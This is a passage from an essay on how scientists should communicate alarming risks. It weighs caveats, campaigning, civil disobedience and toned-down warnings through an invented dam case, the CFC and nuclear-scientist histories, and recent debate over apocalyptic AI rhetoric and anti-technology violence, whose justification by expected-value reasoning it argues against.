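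As the billion-pound row shows, the worse the danger, the harder it is to justify a caveat that drives readers away, because each reader's attention is worth more. This may be surprising, since the most frightening warnings might seem to need the most careful wording. The row assumes that a greater danger would not provoke more attacks or worse ones, which is doubtful. A caveat that drives no readers away is worth adding if it prevents any harm at all.

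The calculation also allows a better chance of repair to outweigh a guard's burns. Douglas leaves open how to weigh harms. She notes that writers on negligence have usually weighed them against benefits in this way, but that others use people's rights and duties to decide which risks are unjustified.

### Three objections

With the first set of numbers, and if the longer draft still halves the added chance, the longer draft is better only if the short one raises a reader's chance of arson by more than about one in 2.2 million. The engineers cannot know whether it does, because nobody can measure whether a paragraph raises that chance by one in a million or one in ten million. Zivony, Kardosh and colleagues (2023) make a similar point in *Ten simple rules for socially responsible science* about studies that shape the public's beliefs: it is hard to trace an effect to one study, so people will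 often disagree about what was reasonably foreseeable.

The objection shows that arithmetic cannot settle close cases about rare violence, but it is much weaker where the harm is common. The engineers could show the draft to twenty residents and ask what it recommends. If five of them answer "demolition", the engineers can foresee that specific misreading. They would also learn whether readers notice the caveat. Zivony and colleagues warn that a paragraph on limitations may not be enough once a study attracts public attention, because people often rely on the title, the abstract or the press release.

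Another objection is that hostile readers can make any text dangerous. In May 2022 a white supremacist murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and left a document that cited a 2018 study of genes and schooling. The study covered about a million people of mainly European ancestry and made no claims about differences between racial groups. Carlson traced the table in the killer's document to a post on the anonymous forum 4chan, made about six weeks after the study appeared, in which a user combined the study's supplementary data with public data on African and European populations. Other users turned the result into an image, and versions of it appeared there more than 5,100 times.

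Another caveat probably would not have stopped these people. In the calculation, *p* would have been the same for both drafts, so careful wording could have reduced the danger only by reducing the number of readers. In Scientific American's *Scientists Must Consider the Risk of Racist Misappropriation of Research*, three researchers, one of whom co-wrote the 2018 study, accepted that scientists cannot anticipate every misuse. But they pointed to the long history of racists using genetics and suggested that funders should require plans for reducing such risks. Hostile readers therefore limit what careful wording can do, but most people who read about a dam are not hostile, and a caveat can help them.

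Some scientists have gone further than adding a caveat. Zivony and colleagues describe a paper that reported "no evidence of anti-Black or anti-Hispanic disparities" in police shootings in the United States. Its authors at first rejected their critics' scientific objections but later retracted the paper, citing people's continued use of it to argue that policing has no racial bias. Misuse alone is no better a reason to retract a finding than to withhold a warning. They could have responded better to the misuse by stating more clearly what the data could not show. Retraction would have been right if the critics' scientific objections were sound.

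The third objection is that foreseeing a misreading does not make it the speaker's fault. A judge who acquits an unpopular defendant may foresee a riot, but the rioters are to blame for it. The objection is correct, and Feinberg's definitions allow for it because they require an unreasonable risk, not merely a foreseen one. But the engineers may have had an equally true statement that would have misled fewer people, whereas the judge had no equally just verdict that would have kept the peace.

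Lefevere and Schliesser describe a driver who leaves the engine running while buying a magazine. A thief takes the car and kills a pedestrian. The thief is to blame for the death, but a court may also find the driver partly responsible, because a reasonable person would have locked the car. This does not reduce the thief's guilt. Douglas takes a similar view of terrorists who use published research. They are "first and foremost responsible", but the researchers may share the responsibility if the misuse was easy to foresee.

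A careless person's responsibility still depends on what care would have prevented. A resident who saw the engineers' names under the spring deadline, panicked and sold a house at a loss can fairly complain that one more sentence would have helped. The burned guard's family has a much weaker complaint, because a sentence about comparing repair with demolition would probably not have stopped the arsonist.

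## The view that scientists should campaign themselves

If the engineers had admitted that they had not compared repair with demolition, the town would have understood the warning better but would still have had no plan. The third view holds that the engineers should have made that comparison, chosen a remedy and argued for it in public until somebody carried it out. Its supporters regard a warning without a remedy as unfinished. Some scientists have followed this view, including the chemist Linus Pauling, who campaigned against nuclear weapons tests.

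Supporters of this view argue that scientists who only give warnings leave others to propose the remedy. Fahnestock explained that readers who learn of a danger soon ask what to do about it. If the engineers do not answer, the dam's owner and the campaigners will, and neither knows much about seepage. The owner will probably propose waiting, and the campaign proposed demolishing every dam in the country.

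Some also treat scientists' behaviour as evidence of what they believe. The philosopher Kathleen Dean Moore, whom Undark interviewed, compares climate change to a house on fire. More than 500 scientists signed a 2013 statement warning of severe damage to the Earth's life-support systems, and Moore wrote that if they had really believed it, "they would be out on the street, demanding action". Wyatt, Gardner and Thierry (2024) argue in *Actions speak louder than words* that if scientists carry on calmly, people may decide that things cannot be so serious.

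This argument works best for actions that protect the scientists themselves. If the engineers quietly sold their own houses below the dam, the neighbours would learn something about the danger. Skipping a protest march reveals less, because an engineer who is terrified of a flood may still stay at home if marches seem useless. Gavin Schmidt, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, similarly told Undark that nobody knows which kind of advocacy will change policy, so scientists can act with integrity by choosing what to do according to "opportunity, effectiveness, and difficulty".

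### Rowland and the ozone layer

The usual example of a scientist who campaigned well is the American chemist Sherwood Rowland. In 1973 he and Mario Molina, a young researcher in his group, began to study what happens to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans. They found that CFCs are so inert that they last for 50 to 150 years, until ultraviolet light in the stratosphere breaks them apart. This frees chlorine atoms, which start a chain reaction that turns ozone into ordinary oxygen (Rowland, 1987). Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer.

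Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina's first paper on CFCs, in *Nature* in June 1974, "passed almost unnoticed". That September they took five copies of a 150-page report to a meeting of the American Chemical Society, which organised a press conference. The national press covered it, and within weeks readers had asked for about 250 more copies of the report. According to *Frank Sherwood Rowland* (Andersen and Gonzalez, 2012), the two chemists immediately called for a ban on aerosol products containing CFCs. Shoppers boycotted these products, and American sales of CFC hairspray and deodorant fell sharply long before the government banned them in 1978. Because the chemists had proposed the remedy themselves, the public could act on it without guessing what they wanted.

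Rowland's campaigning hurt his standing with other scientists. *Sherwood Rowland* (Brooks, 2012) reports that for nearly a decade almost no university chemistry department invited him to speak. The British scientist James Lovelock asked for a "bit of British caution". In his best-known reply, which Undark traces to *The New Yorker* in 1986, Rowland asked what use it was to have a science that could make predictions if scientists would only "stand around and wait for them to come true".

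Campaigning also made Rowland's mistakes more damaging. In 1976, defenders of CFCs suggested that nitrogen in the atmosphere might neutralise the harmful chemicals. Before checking the idea thoroughly, Rowland announced that his estimates of ozone loss had been 20 to 30 per cent too high. The US National Academy of Sciences then delayed a report on CFCs that it had been about to publish. Two months later, Rowland found an error in his new calculations. The Academy's eventual report was so weak that *The New York Times* said it recommended a curb on aerosols, while *The Washington Post* said it opposed a ban. Rowland had been too quick to announce a result that hurt his cause, whereas people often worry that campaigning scientists will hide such results.

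Brooks concludes that the scientists' arguments did not get CFCs banned. He credits the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, two years before governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits these chemicals. He may be right about the treaty, but the American ban on CFC aerosols came seven years before that discovery. Andersen and Gonzalez give Rowland and Molina far more credit, but they were writing an obituary of a man they admired, and both had worked on the treaty.

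### How far Oreskes's duty reaches

Rowland is also the main example in *What Is the Social Responsibility of Climate Scientists?*, an essay by Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science who trained as a geologist. Oreskes (2020) argues that scientists have a "sentinel" duty to warn society of threats that ordinary people have no other way of knowing about. She adds that taxpayers fund most basic research in the United States, which makes the public something like the scientists' client. She imagines what would have happened if Rowland and his colleagues had published only in journals. Fifty years later, doctors would have noticed that skin cancers and cataracts were soaring, and a commission would have found the old papers, but it would have been too late to act.

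Oreskes thinks scientists must do more than publish accurate papers, but she doesn't think they must campaign for a remedy. Once they have given a warning, people will ask them what to do. She advises restraint in most cases, because the knowledge that reveals a danger seldom covers its legal, economic and social solutions. She thinks scientists should keep to what she calls their proximate expertise. As a geochemist, she feels able to discuss storing carbon dioxide underground, but she refers questions about carbon pricing to others. Scientists keep their rights as citizens, and she thinks they may sometimes take a stand as both scientists and citizens, for example to defend public health.

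By this standard, the engineers had to tell the town about the leak. They could also recommend new drains over a new wall, since that choice falls within their trade. If a reporter asked them whether the town should move, they should have referred the reporter to someone else.

Rowland does not fully meet the standard. A chemist can say that the reaction will continue as long as people release CFCs, but whether to ban spray cans, tax them or wait for substitutes also depends on costs, about which a chemist has no special knowledge. Oreskes praises Rowland without saying whether he overstepped. If he did, it was only slightly, because the remedy was to stop releasing the chemical that caused the problem.

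The step from warning to remedy is longer for climate change. Schmidt told Undark that climate researchers are usually not experts on policy, and that it is uncertain whether a carbon tax or tradable emission permits would work better. This weakens the claim that silent scientists leave the remedy to people who know less, since economists know less than climate modellers about the danger but more about carbon taxes. A warning without a remedy may be incomplete, but the people who gave it need not supply the remedy themselves. The engineers could have brought in an economist and a planner before publishing, or at least named them in the statement. Without such arrangements, the referral may come too late, since the campaign against the dam formed within a month.

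### The argument for civil disobedience

Capstick, Thierry and colleagues (2022), in *Civil disobedience by scientists helps press for urgent climate action*, ask much more of scientists than Oreskes does. They argue that civil disobedience works, that scientists who risk arrest show the public how strongly they believe the evidence, that such protest is ethical, and that it reveals what is blocking change. Their conditions are that someone is unjustly undermining people's rights to life and well-being, that the action avoids harm and has a chance of working, and that protesters have tried other means first. Following Rawls, they argue that protesters who meet these conditions can break a particular law while respecting the legal system as a whole.

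They answer critics who say scientists should stay neutral by arguing that neutrality is a habit that developed over time, and that presenting evidence soberly to powerful people is "conveniently unthreatening to the status quo". They also declare that they have all taken part in or supported groups that carry out civil disobedience.

Supporters of this view rely mostly on evidence that movements in general can work. They cite an analysis of campaigns against fossil fuel projects around the world, which found that civil disobedience improved the chance of success beyond what other tactics achieved, but this does not show what scientists add by joining in. They also mention that the British Parliament declared a climate emergency after the Extinction Rebellion protests of 2019, though a declaration does not itself cut emissions. Wyatt and colleagues, who belong to scientists' protest groups,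 concede that activists "lack much of an evidence base" about what works in which contexts.

The condition of last resort limits the argument further. Capstick and colleagues think that climate scientists meet it because they have tried other means for decades. The dam engineers published their statement only a month ago, so they would have to try the regulator, the newspapers and the courts before turning to civil disobedience. Scientists who have just discovered a danger will almost never meet this condition.

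### Interviews with 47 climate scientists

Climate scientists disagree about whether they should campaign, and Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, tried to find out why. The researchers approached 60 people and interviewed 47 of them between April and August 2018, 27 in the United States and 20 in the United Kingdom. Forty-one were natural scientists who did climate research, and six mainly helped such scientists to communicate. The interviews lasted 70 minutes on average, and 36 were face to face. The researchers coded the transcripts line by line and grouped the codes into four main concerns.

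Two of the concerns count against advocacy. Political values might bias a scientist's research or make others suspect bias, and scientists who speak outside their field abuse their authority, because the public cannot tell where the field ends. The other two count in favour. Scientists should defend science when others misuse it, and they have a duty as experts and citizens to warn of harm. One interviewee compared a silent scientist to a doctor who does not tell a patient they have cancer. Scientists on both sides said they were protecting the integrity of science.

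Much of the disagreement was about where informing people ends and advocacy begins. In one example, a scientist briefs policymakers without recommending anything, sees no change in policy, decides that they must have misunderstood and briefs them again. But the policymakers may have understood and disagreed. By assuming that they misunderstood, the scientist has also assumed that the facts require a particular policy. Staying out of the debate had risks too, as one interviewee said that people had taken silence as support for the other side.

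Many of the younger scientists wanted to do more but feared for their careers. The interviewees worried mainly about losing credibility with colleagues, and Rowland's loss of invitations for a decade suggests that this fear is realistic. Campaigning could also reduce the public's trust in scientists. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* explains opponents' argument that scientists have influence because people see them as impartial. Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues (2026), in *Climate advocacy and activism by scientists*, conclude from a review of the research that the effect depends on who advocates, how, and to whom.

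Messling and colleagues recruited some interviewees through recommendations from other interviewees, so their study shows which reasons scientists give but not how common each one is. The interviews also took place four years before Capstick and colleagues published their case for breaking the law.

### Schneider's conflict between honesty and effect

Scientists who campaign need supporters, and a frightening message without caveats may win more of them. The climatologist Stephen Schneider gave the best-known statement of this problem to *Discover* magazine in 1989. Critics have often quoted him selectively. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon wrote in *APS News*, the American Physical Society's newspaper, that Schneider had said "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Schneider had never said this, and Simon told the editor after the issue had gone to print that the quotation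 was wrong. Schneider then replied in the same newspaper with the whole passage.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider said that scientists have a duty to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But they are also human beings who want a better world, he said, and here that meant reducing the risk of disastrous climate change. To do that they need broad public support, which requires a lot of press coverage. In his view, scientists therefore have to present "scary scenarios", simplify and dramatise their claims, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula can solve. He said each scientist must decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant "being both".

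Critics usually left out that last sentence and the phrase about the bind. Schneider explained that he had been complaining about soundbites, which give nobody enough time to be either "honest" or "effective". By "honest" he meant covering all the caveats, and by "effective" he meant covering all the plausible threats.

The full passage shows that he was describing a dilemma, not recommending exaggeration, but some difficulties remain. Making "little mention" of doubts to win support goes beyond leaving them out for lack of time, and a balance between honesty and effect suggests giving up some of one for the other. He ends with a hope but does not explain how a scientist could avoid this trade-off.

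Schneider offered two methods elsewhere, which his critics also left out. Scientists can use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and they can publish at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that curious readers can find the caveats. The engineers might tell a television reporter that the dam is like a tyre with a bulge, which could last for years but which nobody should put off replacing. The longer publications would help fewer people, since most who see a leaflet will never open a technical report. The metaphor also puts the danger and the doubt in one sentence, whereas Schneider put his most important qualification in a separate sentence at the end, where his critics could easily drop it.

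He also urged scientists to tell their audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, but that "what to do" is a choice about values. By making this distinction, the engineers could campaign for new drains without presenting their recommendation as a scientific finding. Audiences may miss the distinction, however. Some of the scientists whom Messling and colleagues interviewed had said explicitly that they were speaking as citizens, but audiences still saw them as experts.

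### Rejecting a remedy after proposing one

Engineers who have already proposed a remedy find it easier to reject someone else's. If they had asked for new drains within two years, they could correct the spring deadline without giving the owner an excuse for delay, because they could add that they still want the drains but not demolition. The campaigners could also no longer claim that the engineers supported demolition.

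Scientists can prepare for unlawful tactics in the same way. If they publicly accept the conditions Capstick and colleagues set, they can condemn an arson attack for breaching them without condemning every protester who breaks the law. They would still need to say whether "avoids harm" allows cutting a fence or smashing a control panel.

Scientists who join the movement lose some of this advantage. If the engineers had chained themselves to the gates, they could still have condemned the fire, but the owner could have pointed to a photograph of them beside the other protesters. They would also have had to criticise people they had worked with, which is harder than criticising strangers.

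A group must also agree on a remedy before it can propose one. Three engineers who inspected the same dam might agree on new drains, but several hundred scientists who sign a warning may agree on little except the danger, and they will lose signatures with every remedy they add to the text. Individual signers can publish their own proposals, but a signer who later rejects a campaign's demand does so only on their own behalf.

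## The view that alarming warnings should be toned down or kept among specialists

On the fourth view, scientists who agree only about the danger are often right not to frighten the public at all. The dam engineers should have gone privately to the people who could lower the water or order a repair. If they had to address the town, they should have used the calmest words available. Engineers can follow either piece of advice without the other, by sending a regulator a terrifying private letter or a town a soothing public one.

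Alarm itself does harm. In the invented town, it made a resident sell a house at a loss and may have helped prompt a man to go out with petrol. It can also produce bad policy. If the campaign won and the government demolished every dam in the country, towns whose dams had no seepage would lose their water supply. Yet the owner could reduce the danger within days by lowering the reservoir a few metres, and one phone call might be enough to make that happen. Some scientists have regretted raising alarms. James Watson signed a 1974 letter asking colleagues to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments and later wished he hadn't.

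Software security works partly on this principle. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the program's maker first and publish after the maker has had time to fix it, because publication shows criminals where to break in. By contrast, a public warning about the dam doesn't help anyone damage it, and the townspeople can use it, for instance to plan an escape route or reconsider buying a house. Secrecy does the least harm when a few specialists can remove the danger and a warning would only worry everyone else.

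### Abrams's case for less apocalyptic language

Jordyn Abrams, a research fellow at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, applies this view to AI in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026). Abrams argues that people who believe the end is near tolerate more risk, which makes them more willing to support or commit extreme acts. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", justified nearly twenty years of bombings as a way to save humanity from technological disaster. The Islamic State uses prophecies of the last days to create urgency. The man accused of firebombing the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026 had told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race.

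Abrams mostly blames technology executives for the apocalyptic talk, but she does not want them to keep quiet. She calls it "absolutely necessary" for AI leaders to be open about risks, and approvingly quotes a call for "sober, fact-based" discussion from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. So she supports toning down warnings but not keeping them among specialists.

Her evidence is a set of cases in which apocalyptic belief came before violence, without a comparison group of believers who stayed peaceful. That group appears to be large. In a 2022 poll she cites, nearly 40 per cent of Americans said that they were living in the end times, and almost none of them have carried out attacks. Apocalyptic belief may still matter among the few people who are already close to violence.

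Surveys do not settle the matter either. In GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), Abrams quotes a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. Fear may lead people to accept violence, but people who already accept violence may also be drawn to frightening ideas, and losing a job could produce both attitudes. UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026) reports that general support for political violence stayed largely stable among more than 8,000 adults from mid-2024 to mid-2025. A later preprint listed on the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence* page reports a decrease by mid-2026, a few months after the attack on Altman's home. These surveys do not rule out Abrams's worry, though, because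 one person can burn a house even if overall support for violence falls.

### When the stakes seem unlimited

Abrams writes that extremists believe "traditional ethical rules no longer apply" in the end of days. Simple arithmetic seems to support them and to make ordinary restraint a mistake. Suppose somebody believes that AI will kill all 8 billion people alive, and considers killing one person to prevent it. If only the number of deaths matters, the killing saves as many lives as it takes, on average, when it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 8 billion. If the would-be killer also counts future generations, a still smaller reduction is enough. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any reduction is enough.

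Toning down a warning does not remove the risk that someone will use it to justify killing. If scientists cut their stated chance of extinction from ten per cent to one per cent, the expected loss is still 80 million lives, and someone who compares expected deaths will still consider one killing a small loss by comparison.

But the sum leaves out the chance that an attack makes extinction more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack has a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing extinction by scaring companies into stopping, and a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction by discrediting campaigners who would have won a good safety law. The attack then raises the risk of extinction by nine in ten million, which adds 7,200 expected deaths to the victim's. Higher stakes increase the size of an attack's expected effect, whether good or bad, and an attacker who cannot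 tell which chance is larger has more reason to hold back as the stakes grow.

Many people would reject any attempt to justify violence by counting the lives it might save. A surgeon may not kill one patient to give the organs to five others, even if all five would survive. Some philosophers think such prohibitions can be overridden when enough lives are at stake, but even they would normally ask for good evidence that the act was necessary and would work. Nobody could offer that evidence for throwing a firebomb at one executive's house. A rule that permitted violence by anyone who foresaw a catastrophe would also permit it by Kaczynski and the Islamic State, who were just as certain that they were right.

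Violence can be wrong and self-defeating no matter how great the danger is. Scientists can say so without lowering their estimate of the danger, and this answers an attacker's reasoning more directly than using milder language would.

### What drives attacks on technology

Many people who attack technology have no interest in what AI scientists say. In *War Against Technology*, Mauro Lubrano (2026), who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, lists recent attacks in Europe and North America. In November 2025, an anarchist cell set fire to the building site of an AI data centre in Meudon, France, and accused its owner of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide. Early in 2026, attackers burned power cables in Berlin, cutting off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The Vulkangruppe, a German anarchist network, claimed responsibility and said it was resisting the fossil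 fuel industry and data centres' demand for electricity. In April, anarchists used incendiary devices at a research centre under construction in Pisa and denounced the links between research and war.

These groups acted because of surveillance, pollution and war. The Vulkangruppe has been active since 2011, and Kaczynski began his bombings in 1978, so the recent warnings about AI did not prompt either to begin. The man accused of attacking Altman's home is the clear exception on Lubrano's list, since reports describe a manifesto about the existential dangers of AI. Nobody can say how common such exceptions are because, as Lubrano points out, there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, and existing databases list many of them under labels such as "anarchist" or "environmentalist".

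Lubrano's research gives Abrams some support, because it finds a sense of apocalyptic urgency across these ideologies. But the apocalypse the attackers fear is often a police state run by machines or the ruin of the natural world. Lubrano also cites a study that offers a different explanation. When an automated system harms people, they may be unable to find anyone who made the decision, so they direct their anger at visible executives and buildings. Toning down scientists' warnings would not remove this source of anger.

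Silencing the fears could make matters worse. In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) counts the fear of AI-related existential risk among the genuine concerns of lawful, non-violent people, and warns that ignoring, condemning or repressing such concerns may increase the risk of extremism. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly said that the campaign groups Pause AI and Stop AI "reflect genuine public concern, not extremism". Abrams (2026) takes a similar view of lawful opponents. Her essay, *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, describes an Indianapolis councilman who backed a data centre that many of his constituents loudly opposed, but only one person fired shots at his house. Tech Policy Press (2026), which published the essay, summarised her conclusion as a call to address legitimate grievances about AI and not merely police them.

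Someone who turns to violence to prevent a disaster usually believes that the disaster is coming and that no lawful means will stop it. Scientists who issue a warning supply only the first belief. *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a column published in the technology newsletter Platformer days after the firebombing, addressed the second, arguing that people who think they can control AI companies through votes, laws and regulations are much less likely to turn violent. This is a columnist's judgement, not a measurement, but it fits Lubrano's. If it is right, engineers who want to prevent an arson attack need not hide the crack, but they should tell the town when the regulator meets and how to object.

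### Who asks for calmer language

AI companies have an interest in scientists softening their warnings. A week after the attack on Altman's home, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’* (Angelo, 2026) reported remarks that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had made to the *San Francisco Standard*. Lehane said that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". He criticised both those he called "the doomers" and people who promise a life of leisure in beachside homes, but he also wanted the industry to explain why AI would be "really good" for people and their families. In a recent poll, 46 per cent of American voters had viewed AI negatively and only 26 per cent positively, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to want less talk of AI's dangers.

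Altman had asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Platformer's columnist replied that Altman and his fellow executives had spent a decade talking about AI in existential terms. In 2015, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2014, Elon Musk said of AI that "we are summoning the demon". The columnist also has an interest in the matter. He disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival.

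Lehane has an interest in the matter but could still be right. His motives are a reason to ask which statements he wants people to drop. He complained of predictions that had not come true, and people should withdraw their failed predictions no matter who benefits. But they need not stop repeating well-supported warnings because those warnings make customers nervous.

Changing their wording may also do little to help the companies, because it would not address the grievance of people who expect to lose their jobs. In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily says that many Americans are not convinced they will be among the winners, judging by the last twenty years of technology.

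### Changing the tone and changing the claim

People who ask scientists to be less alarming may want them to change only their tone, or to change what they claim about the danger, its probability or its date.

| What the engineers might publish | What a reader would infer | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| "The dam has a one-in-fifty chance of failing in the next ten years." | One in fifty | Nothing |
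| "Would you let your children sleep below a wall with a one-in-fifty chance of failing in ten years?" | One in fifty | Tone, more alarming |
| "The chance of failure over ten years is one in fifty, and the regulator meets on Tuesday to discuss repairs." | One in fifty | Tone, calmer |
| "The dam is performing broadly as expected." | Almost none | Claim, weaker |
| "The dam will burst by spring." | Near certainty | Claim, stronger |

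In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the software developer Alex Wennerberg (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than ten per cent. Wennerberg thought Hubinger sounded as if he were sharing a "fun little factoid". Another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, gave perhaps a 20 per cent chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave the reader dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wennerberg complained that Shlegeris had buried the threat under "dry qualifiers". Both men could have improved their tone without changing their figures. Wennerberg adds that Stop AI, which claims on its posters that AI will kill us all, at least makes the point clearly, but neither researcher said that this was certain to happen.

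A calm tone can mislead too. In Issues in Science and Technology, Briggle argued that facts stripped of all emotion can cause "irrational calm and complacency". He drew on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote in 1984 that people have a duty to "lay ourselves open to the appropriate fear". Engineers can describe a deadly flood risk accurately in the tone of a routine notice, but many readers will then conclude that it can't be serious. The right tone leaves people about as worried as the estimate warrants. No instrument measures this, but the engineers could ask a few residents how likely they now think a flood is.

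A change of tone can meet only part of the demand for less apocalyptic language. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is alarming despite its sober wording. Abrams wants a narrative based "on facts and not fear", but that doesn't help scientists whose best estimate is frightening. To calm readers further, they would have to alter the estimate, and then a family choosing a house, or a regulator choosing which dam to inspect first, would be relying on a false number. If the truth came out, the town would also have good reason to ignore the engineers' next reassurance.

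Some critics want scientists to change the claim because they think it is false. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) groups "doomers" with "boosters" because both believe that the arrival of powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. Whether these critics are right depends on the evidence, not on the risk of violence. If they are right, scientists should withdraw the warnings even if the warnings never lead to violence.

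### Quiet warnings that nobody acts on

Keeping a warning among specialists works only if they act on it. The dam's owner would have to pay for the repair, and the regulator may rely on the owner's own inspectors. Rowland and Molina's finding about CFCs drew little notice until they held a press conference. A researcher who takes a worry only to an AI company is also relying on people with an interest in delay. According to Platformer, OpenAI lobbied against a California bill on AI safety standards and for a weaker EU AI Act, and it backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm.

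Silence from scientists would not calm the public, because other people would keep talking. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports that enthusiasts can create a sense of desperation by describing AI as inevitable and disruptive. At the dam, residents would still notice the wet ground, and somebody would still print a leaflet giving spring as the deadline. The engineers could not correct it without revealing the estimate they had agreed to keep private. If a clerk then leaked their letter, the town would learn about the danger and the concealment at once, and would probably believe the leaflet.

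The engineers can still call the owner first. They could ask the owner to lower the water by the weekend, tell the regulator the same afternoon, and plan to tell the town in two weeks, or at once if the dam might fail sooner. This gives the specialists time to act and lets the engineers announce the danger together with whatever the owner has done about it. They should set the date for telling the town before they call, because an owner given two weeks will probably ask for two more.

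## Whether warners can control the remedy: nuclear physicists and disarmament

Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb began with a private warning. In June 1945, a month before the first test, seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory wrote a secret memorandum for the committee that advised the Secretary of War. The physicist James Franck chaired the group, and the chemist Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the text. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) did not claim authority on policy. But because they knew of a grave danger that most of the world had never heard of, they thought they were obliged to suggest a remedy.

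In the Franck Report of June 1945, seven Manhattan Project scientists warned that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself, because foreign physicists already understood the basic facts and would need only three or four years to overcome America's lead. They predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and that America's crowded cities would make it an easier target than countries with scattered factories. As a remedy, they proposed an international agreement with real inspection, under which a control board would ration uranium ore or account for every pound mined. They thought other countries would trust America more readily if it first showed the bomb to the world on a barren island instead of dropping it on Japan without warning.

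The government did not take this advice. The project's authorities blacked out some sentences of the memorandum. In August 1945 the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki without first demonstrating the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, about when Franck and colleagues had expected.

The seven had also described a second choice, in case countries could not agree. They said the United States should then delay revealing the bomb, to lengthen its lead, and move people and industry out of the big cities. They calculated that an enemy with ten tons of atomic explosives could destroy 500 square miles, and concluded that the country should leave no area of that size important enough to attack. They admitted that this would be staggeringly difficult. The physicists' warning therefore included arms and protecting civilians from attack from the start. A reader who accepted the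 danger and thought the Soviet Union would never agree could reach the second choice by the scientists' own reasoning.

### Frightening people on purpose

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak openly. That autumn they founded what became the Federation of American Scientists, which had some 3,000 members at its height, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*. Rabinowitch edited an allied magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to *A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965), a history of the movement, the scientists' main arguments were that nobody could keep a monopoly on the bomb, that no effective defence against it existed, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation.

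Unlike the dam engineers, these scientists proposed remedies and campaigned for them. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes two remedies, international control of atomic energy and civilian control of atomic research at home. The title of a 1946 book, *One World or None*, expressed both the main remedy and the threat. Generals and commentators contributed to the book as well as scientists, and Time, in *World War III Preview*, called it a "calm, hair-raising warning".

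Much of the campaign was less calm. The historian Paul Boyer, who had covered these years in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), described a deliberate effort to keep people afraid in a 1986 essay, reprinted in *Fallout* (1998). He wrote it for a new generation of antinuclear activists, of whom he was occasionally one. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Harold Urey began a magazine article in January 1946 with the words "I write this to frighten you." The office manager of the Chicago scientists' group advised one of its speakers to "scare them a little" and to add some science. In 1947 *Reader's Digest* described an imaginary attack on New York that left 389,101 people dead or missing within six weeks, a figure more precise than any real estimate could be. One of the magazine's editors wanted Oppenheimer's help with a similar article, which he hoped to make as sensational as possible using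 only facts that were true or "could be true".

The activists reasoned that frightened people would demand the abolition of atomic weapons, and they almost always ended their speeches and articles by calling for international control. Some people doubted this method at the time. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted more emphasis on what countries could achieve by cooperating. The critic Lewis Mumford thought that the louder the activists shouted, the less people heard. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the government agency in charge of nuclear work, called fear "an unreliable ally". Boyer notes that the agency had an interest in cheerful news about the atom, but Lilienthal's prediction was a good one.

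### How fear came to support the bomb

In January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. The public overwhelmingly supported him. Boyer writes that most Americans had concluded that having more and bigger bombs than anybody else would keep them safe. Officials also offered civil defence, although the scientists had said that no effective defence existed. The book *How to Survive an Atomic Bomb* came out in 1950, and Boyer recalls a generation of children who learned to crouch under their school desks.

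In the *Bulletin* in January 1951, Rabinowitch judged the fear campaign, in which he had played a prominent part, worse than a failure. He called the public "half-educated" because people had learned how terrible the bomb was but not that negotiation offered the best escape from it. Scientists had tried to frighten people into rationality, he wrote, but had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred".

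Unlike the engineers in the dam case, the physicists campaigned themselves. They used frightening descriptions of nuclear war to win support for international control of atomic weapons. The government and the public accepted their account of the danger but chose civil defense and more nuclear weapons instead.

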